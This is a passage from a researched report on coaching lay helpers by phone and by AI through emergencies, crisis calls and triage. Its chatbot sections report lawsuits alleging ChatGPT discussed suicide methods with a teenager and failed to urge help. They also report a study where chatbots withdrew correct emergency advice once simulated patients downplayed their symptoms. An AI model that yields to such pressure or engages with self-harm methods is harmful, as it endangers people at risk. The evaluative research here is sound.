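| Audio kit with flashcards | 122 | 23% |
| One-hour course beforehand | 122 | 88% |

Only the course made a clear difference. More than half of the people with cards or audio kits did not use them as intended. The skill also faded. Of 303 people retested three to nine months after a course, 54.5% could still apply a tourniquet correctly, so many trained helpers would need coaching too.

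A live dispatcher seems to do much better than a recording. In a 2019 trial in Salt Lake City, 246 lay volunteers followed a dispatcher's scripted telephone instructions to apply one of two commercial tourniquets or an improvised one. About 80% stopped the simulated bleeding completely, in a median time of just under three minutes. However, 13% of the simulated patients lost more than 2.5 litres of blood, which the researchers counted as a death.

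Every volunteer in that trial had a dispatcher, so it cannot show how much the instructions added. It also measured success differently from the stadium trial, though the gap between 23% and 80% is wide. In the Russian manikin trial, a recording guided chest compressions about as well as a live dispatcher did. People applying a tourniquet may need a live coach more, because each step depends on the one before and a recording continues even if the strap is in the wrong place.

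Cards have sometimes worked better than they did in the stadium. In *Just-in-Time to Save Lives*, Goolsby, Branting and colleagues found that cards raised the success rate from 20% to 44% among 194 volunteers. In *Efficacy of publicly accessible tourniquets*, Bordonaro, Negro and colleagues (2025) reviewed ten simulation trials with 1,869 lay people. None of the trials tested a live coach. With the most common tourniquet, 16 to 20% of people succeeded without help, 22 to 70% with cards, recordings or the maker's instructions, and 88 to 92% after a formal course.

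Three of those trials had the acknowledged limitation that they did not test whether people could tell when a tourniquet was necessary. This matters because lay people underestimate blood loss. The American campaign Stop the Bleed recommends teaching the public to treat a loss of 165 ml as life-threatening. When 175 college students watched clips of simulated bleeding, they mostly rated that amount as minimal, mild or moderate. A coach should therefore ask what the helper can see, such as blood spurting or pooling on the floor, rather than whether the bleeding is "serious".

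The dispatchers' script also covers missing equipment. If the caller has no stick to twist, the dispatcher tells them to pull the knot as tight as they can and hold it until help arrives, according to the IAED Journal, a magazine for emergency dispatchers. The dispatcher also explains that the strap often hurts and must stay tight. Another article in the magazine reminds dispatchers to keep someone pressing on the wound while a second person looks for materials.

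### Guiding a birth by phone

Dispatchers get little practice at births. *Prehospital Births in the Region of Southern Denmark* reports 310 in more than eight years, about one for every 3,700 ambulance runs.

Hänninen, Toiviainen and Nordquist (2025), in *Emergency dispatchers as instructors of laypersons in unplanned out-of-hospital deliveries*, asked 31 Finnish dispatchers to write about a fictitious birth call and interviewed five lay people who had delivered a baby on a dispatcher's instructions. The dispatchers wrote that they struggled to picture the scene from the caller's words. They wanted video to judge how far labour had progressed, how much the mother was bleeding and how the baby was doing. Some described helpers who were unwilling to look between the mother's legs, which left the dispatcher unable to follow the birth.

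The lay helpers valued clear instructions, but several found the advice not to pull the baby confusing. They also reported gaps, such as what to do about the umbilical cord and afterbirth. In all five cases someone had first called a maternity hospital, but no helper had a midwife on the line when the baby came. One helper was driving at 220 km/h while holding a phone to one ear, so a coach should find out early whether the caller is in a car and have the driver stop.

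The hardest case in the dispatchers' accounts was an unconscious, bleeding mother beside a baby who needed resuscitation. One dispatcher would have the helper roll the mother onto her side and start resuscitating the baby, but admitted that one person could not look after both.

Keeping the baby warm is a simpler task, but the instructions for it have been poor. Goodwin, Kirby and colleagues (2024), in *Inequalities in birth before arrival at hospital in South West England*, examined 30 calls and spoke with 18 health workers and 22 members of the public. One of the two call systems used in the UK told callers to put the baby between the mother's legs, while the other told them to use her chest or tummy. Parents who had learned about skin-to-skin contact before the birth found the first instruction bewildering.

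Neither system explained how to keep the baby warm. Parents said they could not think clearly and would have preferred specific tasks, such as closing the windows, putting a hat on the baby or swapping a wet towel for a dry one. One system also told callers to peel away the amniotic sac, although none of the babies in the calls was born in one. Callers and call-handlers lost time discussing the sac before anyone dried the baby.

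Of 184 babies whose temperature the hospitals recorded, 64 (35%) arrived too cold. These figures do not show which script was better, because all the hospitals were in one region and the babies may have cooled after the ambulance crew arrived. By the time the study appeared, one system had changed its instructions and similar changes to the other were awaiting approval.

A midwife watching by video may be able to coach a lay person through most of a birth. Aranda-García, Santos-Folgar and colleagues (2022), in *Dispatcher, Can You Help Me?*, randomly assigned 38 lifeguards to manage a simulated birth alone or with a midwife watching through their smart glasses. With the midwife's help, 35% completed every step and 80% placed the baby skin-to-skin, while none of the lifeguards working alone did either. The midwife also sent pictures showing where to put their hands, which the lifeguards rated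 as very helpful. The simulated birth had no complications. The study also had no group coached by telephone, so the benefit may have come more from the midwife than from the glasses.

### Poisonings and overdoses

A poison centre often helps most by telling people to stay at home. American centres handled 2,418,426 cases in 2024, according to America's Poison Centers (2026). The Minnesota Regional Poison Center's *2024 Annual Report* states that 92% of exposures in homes were safely managed there, and that 76% of callers would otherwise have sought emergency care. Both figures are the centre's own, and the second is a guess about what callers would have done.

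*An Analysis of Clinical Outcomes of Exploratory Pediatric Metformin Ingestions* covers 669 cases from the Texas centres' records, nearly all of them young children who had swallowed metformin, a diabetes medicine, while exploring. In 175 cases the family was already on the way to hospital. Of the 474 others with a recorded decision, 445 (94%) stayed where they were, and the centre sent 29 to hospital.

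The caller has the easier tasks of reading out the label, counting the missing tablets, giving the child's age and weight, and watching for the signs the specialist describes. The coach makes the difficult judgement. Telling a caller they can stay at home is a reassurance, so it requires the same high level of confidence as telling them CPR is unnecessary. An AI that confused metformin with metoprolol, a heart drug that can be dangerous to a small child, could give reassuring advice that leads to the child's death. It should ask the caller to spell the drug's name or send a photograph of the packet.

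An opioid overdose slows or stops breathing. Naloxone can reverse this, and lay people can give it as a nasal spray. For the first time, the American Heart Association's guidelines (2025) include instructions for the public on when to use naloxone. They list slow or shallow breathing, gurgling, drowsiness, small pupils and blue or grey lips among the signs of an overdose.

Callers also describe agonal breathing as gurgling, so a coach on the phone may not be able to tell an overdose from a cardiac arrest. Either way, if the person is unresponsive and not breathing normally, the helper should start CPR while someone else fetches naloxone, which does little harm to someone who has not taken opioids.

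Overdose lines serve people who use drugs alone. The operator takes the caller's location at the start, stays on the line and sends help if the caller stops answering. If a friend is in the room, the operator can also talk the friend through giving naloxone. Otherwise the operator has nobody to coach, and the caller has to agree to the rescue while still able to speak. An AI could monitor callers this way only if it could reliably reach emergency services.

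### When help is hours or days away

A doctor advising a ship may have to manage an illness for days, whereas a dispatcher usually has to keep a patient alive only for minutes. Most cargo ships carry no doctor, but international rules require governments to provide ships with free medical advice by radio or satellite at any hour. The officer responsible for medical care has some training and a medicine chest with known contents, so the doctor can ask for an injection, stitches or a course of antibiotics and have the officer report back every few hours. If that is not enough, the doctor can advise the captain to change course or request an evacuation.

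Video lets the doctor see a wound or a rash, but the connection at sea may be poor. Aranda-García and colleagues suggest studying smart glasses on fishing boats and aircraft, but warn that they need a good internet connection. In places like these, a coach should give the crew a written plan before the connection drops, including the signs that should make them call again.

Novices can perform ultrasound scans when a coach can see the result of each movement. The novice holds the probe while an expert elsewhere watches the image and tells them to slide or tilt it. Astronauts on the International Space Station have scanned each other this way. Software can now guide the probe for some heart scans, and nurses with no ultrasound experience have obtained usable images with it. A badly placed probe usually only wastes time. Misreading the image is more dangerous, because a novice who sees no internal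 bleeding may have missed it.

### Four tests of what a coach can hand over

Whether a coach should hand over a task depends partly on whether a mistake can be undone, whether the helper can see if the task has worked, whether the equipment is at hand, and how soon a professional can arrive. Two tasks can be compared in a Swedish simulation because both involved the same patient and the same coach.

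*Effects of an advanced first aid course or real-time video communication* (2024) studied 90 construction workers and apprentices in teams of three. Each team had 90 seconds to deal with the badly bleeding leg and blocked airway of a simulated patient who had fallen five metres.

| Help | Bleeding controlled | Airway managed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 10 teams | 0 of 10 |
| Live video coaching | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
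| Six-hour course, 4 to 6 weeks earlier | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Video coaching worked well for controlling bleeding but much less well for managing the airway, where practice beforehand seemed to matter more. The four tests help explain this difference.

| Test | Pressing on a bleeding leg | Opening a blocked airway |
|---|---|---|
| Can a mistake be undone? | Yes. The helper can press harder or move their hands. | Mostly. The helper can try again, but rough handling may harm an injured neck. |
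| Can the helper see success? | Yes. The blood stops. | Poorly. The chest may heave even when no air gets in. |
| Is the equipment at hand? | Hands and any cloth will do. | Hands are enough to lift the jaw, but other methods need special devices. |
| Can it wait for a professional? | No, if the bleeding is severe. | No. |

The comparison could be biased because the researchers assigned teams by the dates they could attend, and the assessors knew who had received help. The coach also followed a checklist that puts severe bleeding before the airway, so some teams may have run out of time.

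A poor score on one test does not rule a task out. Let q be the chance that a coached helper does the task properly, B the benefit if they do, and H the harm if they do it badly, both compared with the best alternative until a professional arrives. Coaching is worthwhile when qB is greater than (1 − q)H, or

q > H / (H + B)

This has the same form as the action threshold for CPR, but the uncertainty is about the helper's performance instead of the diagnosis. Suppose a bad tourniquet does half as much harm as a good one does good. Trying is then worthwhile only if the helper has at least a one in three chance of getting it right. The stadium staff with audio kits (23%) fall below that threshold, and the callers in Salt Lake City (80%) are well above it. Telling someone to apply a tourniquet could therefore be bad advice when the instruction only appears on a screen, even if it would be good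 advice from a coach who checks each step.

The estimate of H is invented, and not every failed tourniquet makes the bleeding worse. A failed attempt on the airway usually leaves the patient little worse off, so even a 40% chance of success is well worth taking. B depends on how soon a professional can arrive. Stitching a wound may help a great deal when the nearest port is three days away, but it adds almost nothing when an ambulance is three minutes away.

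### Where AI has been tried

Much less is known about AI coaching these tasks. *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Models in First-Aid Scenario Recognition and Management* (West, Edwards and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet three times on each of five written cases: a drowning, an animal bite, an opioid overdose, a lightning strike and frostbite. Both models identified every emergency and earned full marks for advice on when to seek professional help. On first aid, Claude scored 2.0 out of 2 and GPT-4o scored 1.5, partly because it left out naloxone for the overdose.

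These scores probably overstate how well the models would coach. The researchers told them to answer as first-aid experts and asked directly when to seek professional help, which a frightened helper might not think to do. They also used Claude to draft the cases, which could have favoured it, and a single researcher scored the answers. Both models are now far behind the best available, so their failure to mention naloxone is weak evidence about current systems. No helper had to follow the advice, which is a more lasting gap in the evidence.

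Simpler automation has gone further in one case. *Blood Vessel Occlusion by the Layperson Audiovisual Assist Tourniquet (LAVA TQ)* (Goolsby, Dacuyan-Faucher and colleagues, 2023) describes a tourniquet with built-in audiovisual instructions. An earlier trial with 147 people had found it much easier to use than the standard type, but its mechanical design was also different, so the instructions may not explain the whole improvement. For places without a connection, developers have built an offline first-aid model, HandsOnAid.

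### Whose rules apply

A coach can reason correctly and still give outdated advice. In October 2025 the American Heart Association began recommending cycles of five back blows followed by five abdominal thrusts for conscious adults and children who are choking. Its earlier advice for children was abdominal thrusts alone. For infants, it now recommends five back blows followed by five chest thrusts with the heel of one hand, and advises against abdominal thrusts because they can cause injury. Australian guidance uses chest thrusts instead of abdominal thrusts for adults as well.

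A language model has probably been trained on many pages that give the older American advice, and on pages written for other countries. Its developers should therefore supply the current local rules rather than rely on its training. Tests should also use current local rules. West and colleagues graded their models against guidelines from 2020, so a model that followed newer advice could have lost marks.

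Rules on tourniquets vary too. According to a 2007 review, *Tourniquets for the control of traumatic hemorrhage*, people with only basic training should probably rely on direct pressure. Its author had attended a hunter who bled to death from an arrow wound after his nephew tied a belt too loosely and on the wrong side of the wound. The regional ambulance guidelines described in *Increasing prehospital tourniquet use attributed to non-indicated use* still reserve tourniquets mainly for life-threatening bleeding that pressure has not controlled. The paper also notes there is no agreed definition of when a patient needs a tourniquet.

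The safest default is to follow the guidelines of the place where the patient is, so the AI needs the location to choose its instructions as well as to send an ambulance. Once a local dispatcher joins the call, the AI should leave the instructions to the dispatcher, because hearing two different methods can confuse the helper even when both are acceptable. If someone is already giving abdominal thrusts to a choking adult in the United States, the AI can add "now five hard blows between the shoulder blades" without explaining that the advice has changed.

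## Crisis lines: risk questions, support for worried relatives, and sending help

On a suicide crisis line, the caller is often the person in danger, and the counsellor has no physical task to teach. Most of the help comes from the conversation, so a caller who feels treated impersonally and hangs up misses most of the help.

Much of the research comes from the US 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, a network of more than 200 local centres called the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline until 2022. It has received 23.3 million calls, texts and chats since July 2022, according to KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026). The lay helpers in this kind of emergency are third-party callers, who call because they are worried about someone else. They make roughly a quarter of calls, according to early Lifeline data cited in *Third-party callers to the national suicide prevention lifeline*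 (Gould, Lake and colleagues, 2022).

### How a crisis call runs

The guide to 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)* divides a call into three phases. In the first, the counsellor makes contact with the caller and checks for immediate danger. Counsellors must ask everyone two questions: "Have you had any thoughts of suicide in the past few days ..." and "Have you taken any action to harm yourself today?"

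Both questions should come within about five minutes, or five to seven messages in a text conversation. The first covers several days because some callers will admit to an earlier thought before they admit to a current one. A person who answers yes to the second may need emergency care before the conversation continues.

In the second phase, the counsellor listens to the caller's story, fills in what is missing and works out a plan. If the caller has had thoughts of suicide, the counsellor must explore the desire to die, the intent and capability to act, and any buffers, such as a sense of purpose or ties to other people. Many callers have the desire. The theory behind this scheme predicts that danger becomes imminent when desire, intent and capability are all present. Nobody had tested that prediction when Gould, Lake and colleagues (2016) wrote *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention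 Lifeline...*.

The plan covers the caller's warning signs, ways of coping, distractions, friends and professionals to contact, and how to make the surroundings safer. Ideally the caller ends up with a written copy. In the last phase, the counsellor ends the conversation and offers a follow-up contact if the caller needs one.

### Fixed questions in the counsellor's own words

A CPR instruction works if the helper carries it out, whatever she thinks of the dispatcher. A crisis counsellor needs the caller to disclose something painful and then keep to a plan after the call. Saying "We're going to do CPR" works partly because the dispatcher assumes the helper will agree, but a counsellor who assumed agreement could drive the caller away. The Lifeline therefore specifies what counsellors must find out but lets them choose the words.

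Poor contact also leaves the counsellor with less information. Gould and colleagues collected counsellors' reports on 491 calls from people the counsellors judged to be at imminent risk. When callers engaged little, counsellors more often answered "don't know" to questions about the caller's risks. They also intervened without consent in 54% of those calls, compared with 18% of calls with high engagement. Some of this gap is probably due to the callers' condition, since people who are intoxicated or already harming themselves are harder to engage.

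Leaving everything to the counsellor's judgement also has drawbacks. For *Comparing Models of Helper Behavior to Actual Practice in Telephone Crisis Intervention* (2007), Mishara and colleagues silently monitored 2,611 calls to 14 US centres. They thought the calls might have saved some lives, but helpers did not assess suicide risk systematically and gave a few unacceptable responses. In the 1,431 crisis calls whose outcomes they analysed, callers did better when the helper showed empathy and respect and worked with them to solve problems. Active listening, the skill most people associate with crisis lines, was not clearly related to outcomes.

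Training does not necessarily close the gap in risk assessment. According to the grant database Grantome, a trial of Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training (ASIST), a common course for counsellors, randomly assigned 18 centres to three training dates so that centres still waiting for the course could serve as the comparison. The final data covered 1,507 monitored calls to 17 centres in 2008 and 2009. By the end of their calls, people who had spoken to trained counsellors were more likely to feel less suicidal, less depressed and more hopeful.

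Yet the trained counsellors were no more likely than the others to ask about past attempts or current plans, according to the Suicide Prevention Resource Center's summary, *ASIST's Impact on Crisis Center Counselors*. They also didn't show more empathy or build better rapport. Callers improved more when counsellors explored their reasons for living. This may be how the course worked, but the study randomised centres to the training, not to that technique.

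Requiring the two questions is a sensible response to these findings, because it helps ensure they are asked while leaving the rest of the call open. Software should be good at asking them every time, but asking in a way that gets a true answer is harder.

### Whether the calls help

In *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025) interviewed 437 suicidal callers to 12 centres, on average 13 days after the call. Nearly 98% said the call had helped, and 88.1% said it had stopped them from killing themselves.

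These figures are probably too favourable. Counsellors invited people to the study at the end of the call, which excluded anyone who hung up early, and they did not invite callers who needed emergency services. Callers who had died could not be interviewed. The study also had no comparison group, so it cannot show how many callers would have got through the night without calling.

Assessments made during the call are less favourable. *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 2* (2007) covers 1,085 suicidal callers to eight US centres, whose suicidality fell significantly during the call. The researchers reached 380 of them again within about three weeks. By then, hopelessness and psychological pain had fallen further, but intent to die had not, and 43% had had suicidal thoughts again.

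*Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved by Training...* cites a study by Mishara and colleagues in which suicidal urgency fell in only 16% of users, stayed the same in 76% and worsened in 8%. This may be consistent with the callers' own verdict, since someone can be just as suicidal at the end of a call and still not act that night.

Definitions of success also vary. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, a systematic review, includes a study of 646 calls to the Veterans Crisis Line in which 84% ended favourably, but a referral alone counted as favourable. The reviewers rated the study at high risk of bias.

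For an AI that mostly types, the most relevant comparison is between text and voice services. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a scoping review, found that written crisis services can achieve results similar to spoken ones. Gould and colleagues cite surveys of people who texted with a human at the US service Crisis Text Line. Nearly 90% found the conversation helpful, and nearly half of those who were suicidal felt less so by the end.

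### From agreement to rescue without consent

Under 988 Lifeline's *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024), counsellors must choose the least invasive step that can keep the caller safe. In practice this gives roughly the following order:

1. The caller acts on a safety plan, perhaps with help from a relative or a therapist.
2. The caller goes to a clinic or hospital, or a mobile crisis team of mental health workers comes out.
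3. The counsellor sends police or an ambulance with the caller's agreement.
4. The counsellor sends them without it.

The last step is for callers who have already begun an attempt, or who remain at imminent risk and are unwilling or unable to do anything to reduce it. The counsellor must request help for them, even without their agreement. A supervisor must be available at all hours and ideally approves the request beforehand. Afterwards, the centre must confirm that responders reached the person, and a supervisor reviews the decision, ideally within 72 hours.

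Emergency services are involved in fewer than 2% of Lifeline calls, and the caller agrees in more than half of those cases, according to 988 Lifeline's *Does Vibrant use police intervention for callers, texters and chatters...* (Vibrant Emotional Health is the nonprofit that runs the network). That puts dispatches without consent at under 1% of calls. If that rate held across the 15.8 million calls since 2022, there could still have been up to about 158,000 such dispatches.

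The share is much higher among callers at imminent risk. The table shows what counsellors reported in the study of 491 such calls from 2012.

| Outcome | All 491 calls | The 99 calls with an attempt in progress |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency services sent with consent | 19.1% | 30.3% |
| Emergency services sent without consent | 24.6% | 47.5% |
| Risk fell enough that no rescue was needed | 39.1% | 10.1% |

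In most of the other calls, callers agreed to something less drastic, such as involving a friend.

Before the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline had a common policy, centres did far less. Mishara and colleagues monitored 33 calls in which the caller was attempting suicide. Helpers were known to have sent emergency services in six, and in eight others the caller changed their mind. In the remaining 19, the monitors heard nothing that reduced the danger. The Lifeline's *Policy for Helping Callers at Imminent Risk of Suicide* (2010) was partly a response to such findings, and it became binding on centres in January 2012.

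In the 2012 calls, counsellors sent emergency services in 77% of attempts in progress, compared with 38% in an evaluation from before the policy. The policy probably explains some of that rise, but the centres in the 2012 study were not chosen to match the earlier ones, and the counsellors were reporting on their own work.

### The dispute over rescue without consent

The 988 Lifeline defends the practice in *Why might the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline utilize any sort of...* (2024). It argues that people are usually ambivalent about suicide until the end, and that calling a suicide prevention line is a sign of this ambivalence. Extreme distress also narrows thinking, so a person cannot see other ways to end the pain, and psychosis or intoxication can further impair judgement. On this view, the refusal comes from a state that may pass, but death is permanent.

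In the same document, the 988 Lifeline concedes several of its critics' points. Police are armed, and their encounters with people in crisis have ended in injury and death. Black and Indigenous people, LGBTQI+ people and disabled people face a greater risk of harm. Involuntary treatment can cause trauma and shame, and the patient may get the bill. The Lifeline also calls the efficacy of a police response for preventing suicide "questionable".

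Fear of such a response can also keep people from calling. About one in five US adults worry that using 988 would bring the police or force them into hospital, according to a Pew Charitable Trusts survey reported by CBS News. The peer-support hotline Trans Lifeline wants all interventions without consent to end. It takes this position in *The Problem With 988* (2024), which draws on a survey and interviews with people who have sought help. The 988 Lifeline's revised policy dropped the phrase "active rescue", its old name for the practice. But Jess Stohlmann-Rainey, a former crisis line director, told Mad in America, a web magazine critical of psychiatry, that the new policy "is not that different" in function.

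The action threshold for CPR helps to locate the disagreement, but it needs a change. Unneeded compressions harm only people whose hearts are beating. Police at the door can frighten, injure or bankrupt a caller who really was about to die as well as one who was not, so the harm H counts every time. Let p be the chance that the caller will die if the counsellor only keeps talking, and B the chance that sending help prevents that death. Sending help then does more good than harm when pB > H, or

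p > H / B

Suppose help prevents half of such deaths (B = 0.5). If the total harm of one forced visit is a hundredth as bad as a death, the threshold is 2%. If the harm is a tenth as bad, it is 20%. The threshold rises further if responders sometimes never find the caller. The 2010 policy cites data from a New York centre showing that nearly a third of callers for whom the centre had requested rescue were neither seen nor taken to hospital. If this reduces B by a third, the 20% threshold becomes 30%.

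These inputs are invented. The most important part of H is the people who never call because of what they have heard. It is also the hardest part to measure, because interviews with callers cannot count them. If that group is large, a policy that looks right in each call could still lead to more deaths overall.

The case for acting without consent is strongest when an attempt is under way and the caller has stopped responding, because p is then high and talking can do little more. It is much weaker when the caller has not started an attempt and is still talking. In two fifths of the imminent-risk calls in 2012, the conversation reduced the danger enough that no rescue was needed.

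Practice may also help counsellors avoid some interventions without consent. Volunteers intervened without consent in 43% of their imminent-risk calls, compared with 24% for paid staff, although the callers' risk profiles did not differ by who answered. Volunteers spent about 7 hours a week on the phones, compared with 29 for staff.

### When a relative or friend calls

A worried relative may know the person well and still not know whether he is in danger tonight. The counsellor has to judge his risk from the relative's account and coach the relative through a conversation the counsellor may never hear.

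The 988 Lifeline advises counsellors to find out what the caller knows about the person at risk and get contact details for both of them. The counsellor can then offer a three-way call to speak to that person directly. If that fails, the caller may be able to watch the person until a professional can see them, move anything they might use to harm themselves out of reach, or take them to a hospital or clinic. The caller can remain anonymous if being named would endanger someone, for example where there is violence at home.

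The main study of these calls covers 172, which 30 counsellors at six centres handled between 2016 and 2018. In each call, the counsellor judged that the person the caller was worried about was at imminent risk. Two thirds of the callers were women, and nearly two thirds of the people judged at risk were men. The table lists the main steps the callers agreed to take.

| Step | Share of calls |
|---|---|
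| Contact emergency services | 33.1% |
| Keep watch on the person | 10.5% |
| Talk to the person | 7.6% |
| Take the person to hospital | 7.0% |
| Involve someone else | 7.0% |
| Work with a mobile crisis team | 5.2% |
| Remove access to means of self-harm | 4.7% |
| Encourage the person to contact the Lifeline | 3.5% |

Some of these shares are too low because the form had no box for talking to the person at risk, involving someone else or encouraging contact with the Lifeline. Those steps were recorded only when a counsellor wrote them in. Even so, few callers seem to have ended the call with a practical task other than calling the emergency number. Counsellors themselves contacted the person at risk in only 2.3% of calls.

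When someone called about another person, the counsellor or the caller contacted emergency services in 58% of cases, compared with 43% when the person at risk called. Missing information seems to explain part of the difference. They contacted emergency services in 81% of cases where an attempt was in progress, 37% where it was not, and 67% where the counsellor could not tell. They also did so in 71% of friends' calls, compared with 43% of relatives' calls, perhaps because friends were much less likely to have seen the person face to face.

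A coach can therefore do a lot of good by helping the caller find out. If she is in the next room, the counsellor might say, "Ask him straight out whether he's thinking of killing himself. Then wait, and let him answer." If he says yes, the next step could be, "Tell him you're glad he told you. Would he talk to me if you put me on speaker?" As in CPR coaching, the counsellor should give her one step at a time. She can ask the question in her own words, because he will notice straight away if she sounds scripted.

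Strangers have managed such conversations without a coach. In *Intervening to prevent a suicide in a public place*, a survivor describes a passer-by asking whether there was anybody she could ring. The survivor said there was nobody. The passer-by asked about children, then about a picture, and the survivor took out her phone and showed a picture of her six grandchildren. She then agreed to contact a daughter. Other bystanders rarely helped when interveners tried to involve them, so a coach should not rely on their help.

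Little is known about how third-party cases end. For the 45 calls where counsellors contacted emergency services, their centres knew that responders had found the person in 20 and taken them to hospital in 10. For the 57 calls where the caller contacted emergency services, the centres learned of one person being found. Gould and colleagues could not follow up with the callers or the people they were worried about.

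The best sign that coaching relatives works comes from Quebec, where Mishara and colleagues compared four programmes for the families and friends of suicidal men who would not seek help themselves. In follow-up with 131 participants, the men had fewer suicidal thoughts, attempts and depressive symptoms after all four programmes. However, crises often pass with time, and because the study compared the programmes with one another, it cannot rule out that the men would have improved anyway.

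### Chatbots on both sides of a crisis

People now take the same worries to general-purpose chatbots, and some of the deaths that followed have led to lawsuits. Global News' *'My daughter is gone'* (2026) reported in June that the mother of Alice Carrier, a Canadian woman, was suing OpenAI. Carrier and her girlfriend had both asked ChatGPT for guidance in Carrier's final days, and it allegedly urged neither of them to get help.

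If the allegation is true, ChatGPT failed the girlfriend as well as Carrier, the person at risk. Had the girlfriend contacted Lifeline, a counsellor would have tried to find out how immediate the danger was, then offered to speak to Carrier or suggested what the girlfriend could do. This doesn't require a chatbot to link two users' conversations, which would raise serious privacy problems. Either conversation alone could have given ChatGPT enough reason to recommend getting help.

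In an earlier case, the parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had become his confidant and discussed suicide methods with him, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They say that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 of his mentions of suicide, but that nothing effective followed and the conversations went on. OpenAI expressed sympathy and said it was reviewing the filing. The same day, it outlined safeguards it hoped to improve, including content blocking and users' access to emergency services.

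Lawsuits cannot show how often chatbots fail, because they are filed after a death and leave out everyone a chatbot persuaded to ring a friend. They do suggest which failures to look for, whether or not the company is liable.

The Lifeline's own use of automation has also drawn criticism. *Lawsuit accuses 988 Lifeline, care providers of systemic failures* (WPXI, 2026) reports that Lisa Zoroya is suing 988, Vibrant and several care providers over the death of her husband, Anthony. The suit alleges that when he contacted the service on 30 December 2024, an automated system responded before any counsellor did, and that he told it he had access to the means by which he intended to die. A counsellor then took over. Anthony stopped responding, and the suit alleges that nobody followed up or arranged a welfare check. He was found dead the next day.

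WPXI describes an "automated system", not AI, and it may have been just a fixed list of questions. The alleged failure came later, when a human was handling the contact. An overdose line avoids some of this uncertainty by establishing at the start of the call that it will send help if the caller stops responding. A crisis line or chatbot could ask early on, "If we get cut off, how can I reach you, and who could check on you?" A caller who fears the police might be more willing to have a relative, such as a sister, check on them.

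Chatbots should not send emergency services whenever they detect a risk. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 involves someone in imminent danger, and the software flags 90% of those conversations and 1% of the rest. Fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. Sending police on every flag would force unnecessary visits on a great many people and discourage others from confiding in the chatbot.

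Asking a question has much smaller downsides. After a flag, the chatbot can ask plainly about suicidal thoughts and whether the person has done anything to harm themselves today, then offer to connect them with a human counsellor. If the answers point to immediate danger, it should ask where the person is while they are still replying, because even 988's counsellors cannot track a caller's exact location.

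## Calling emergency services and handing over to people

In a physical emergency, the coach helps the helper keep the patient alive until professionals arrive who can do what the helper cannot. To bring them in (escalation), the coach decides that the patient needs them, gets someone to call, keeps coaching while they travel, and hands over what it knows. On an ordinary emergency call, the first two steps have already happened when coaching begins. An AI that people consult before calling, or instead of calling, has to get all four right.

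### Deciding that the patient needs an ambulance

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) is the best-known test of the first step. It used 60 written cases, varying details such as the patient's race or a relative's reassurance, to collect 960 answers from ChatGPT Health, a consumer feature that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Each time, the chatbot had to choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department now.

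When only one answer was right, ChatGPT Health did well on moderately urgent cases and badly on the most and least urgent ones. It was correct in 93.0% of answers on semi-urgent cases and 76.9% on urgent ones, but only 48.4% on emergencies. In the other 33 of the 64 emergency answers, it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which is under-triage (judging a case less urgent than it is). It over-triaged, or judged the case too urgent, in 64.8% of answers on cases that needed only rest at home, though it never told those patients to go to the emergency department.

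The emergency figure comes from only two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. ChatGPT Health identified the patient's rising carbon dioxide but treated it as less serious because he was "still speaking in full sentences". In 128 further answers about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, it never underestimated the urgency. Girish Nadkarni, one of the researchers, told OPB in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) that the problems arose in cases with an "element of time".

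An AI might advise an asthmatic who can still talk but is getting worse to stay at home, because the emergency is less obvious than when someone has collapsed and is not breathing normally. The AI should therefore ask how fast the patient's condition is changing, and ask again a few minutes later.

Irrelevant details also affected the chatbot's safeguards. When a man said he had thought about taking a lot of pills, all 16 answers showed a banner linking to the 988 Lifeline. None did when the same message included normal blood results.

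OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". According to Medical Economics, the company says users normally answer follow-up questions instead of getting a verdict from a single message.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) give this reply some support in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They put the same four emergency cases to six other models. With the original answer format, the models under-triaged 17% of the time. When the researchers reworded the cases as a patient might and let the models answer freely, the rate was 50%. When they kept that wording but asked for a single letter, it was 21%. Every free answer counted as a miss advised same-day care, often with a condition, such as going to the emergency department if a ketone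 test came back high. A physician who reviewed a sample of 23 answers rated 20 as safe and doubted that the asthma case needed the emergency department. So the 52% is a poor estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies.

A conditional plan is hard for a frightened helper to follow, because she has to decide which condition applies. A coach should turn the condition into a question ("Can he finish a sentence without stopping for breath?") and then give one instruction based on the answer.

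In longer conversations, chatbots may also withdraw sound emergency advice. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) had simulated patients play down their symptoms to health chatbots in Kenya, South Africa and India. The chatbots recognised the emergency at first, then often withdrew their advice although they had learned nothing new. In Kenya, they initially held firm in only 2 of 9 scenarios. The lead researchers work for UserTrace, the company behind the simulation method, and another AI judged the conversations, but the quoted exchanges show the problem clearly. One chatbot agreed with a simulated patient who was 32 weeks pregnant that feeling only a couple of small movements "can be normal".

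Several later tests cover newer models. In July 2026, Xiao, Liao and colleagues asked three chatbots about breathing problems (*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, 2026). Hua, Na and Ayubcha gave 11 models patients' messages that revealed the facts in stages (*CARE-Bench*, 2026). *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) used 112 written psychiatric cases.

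| Test | Emergencies | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
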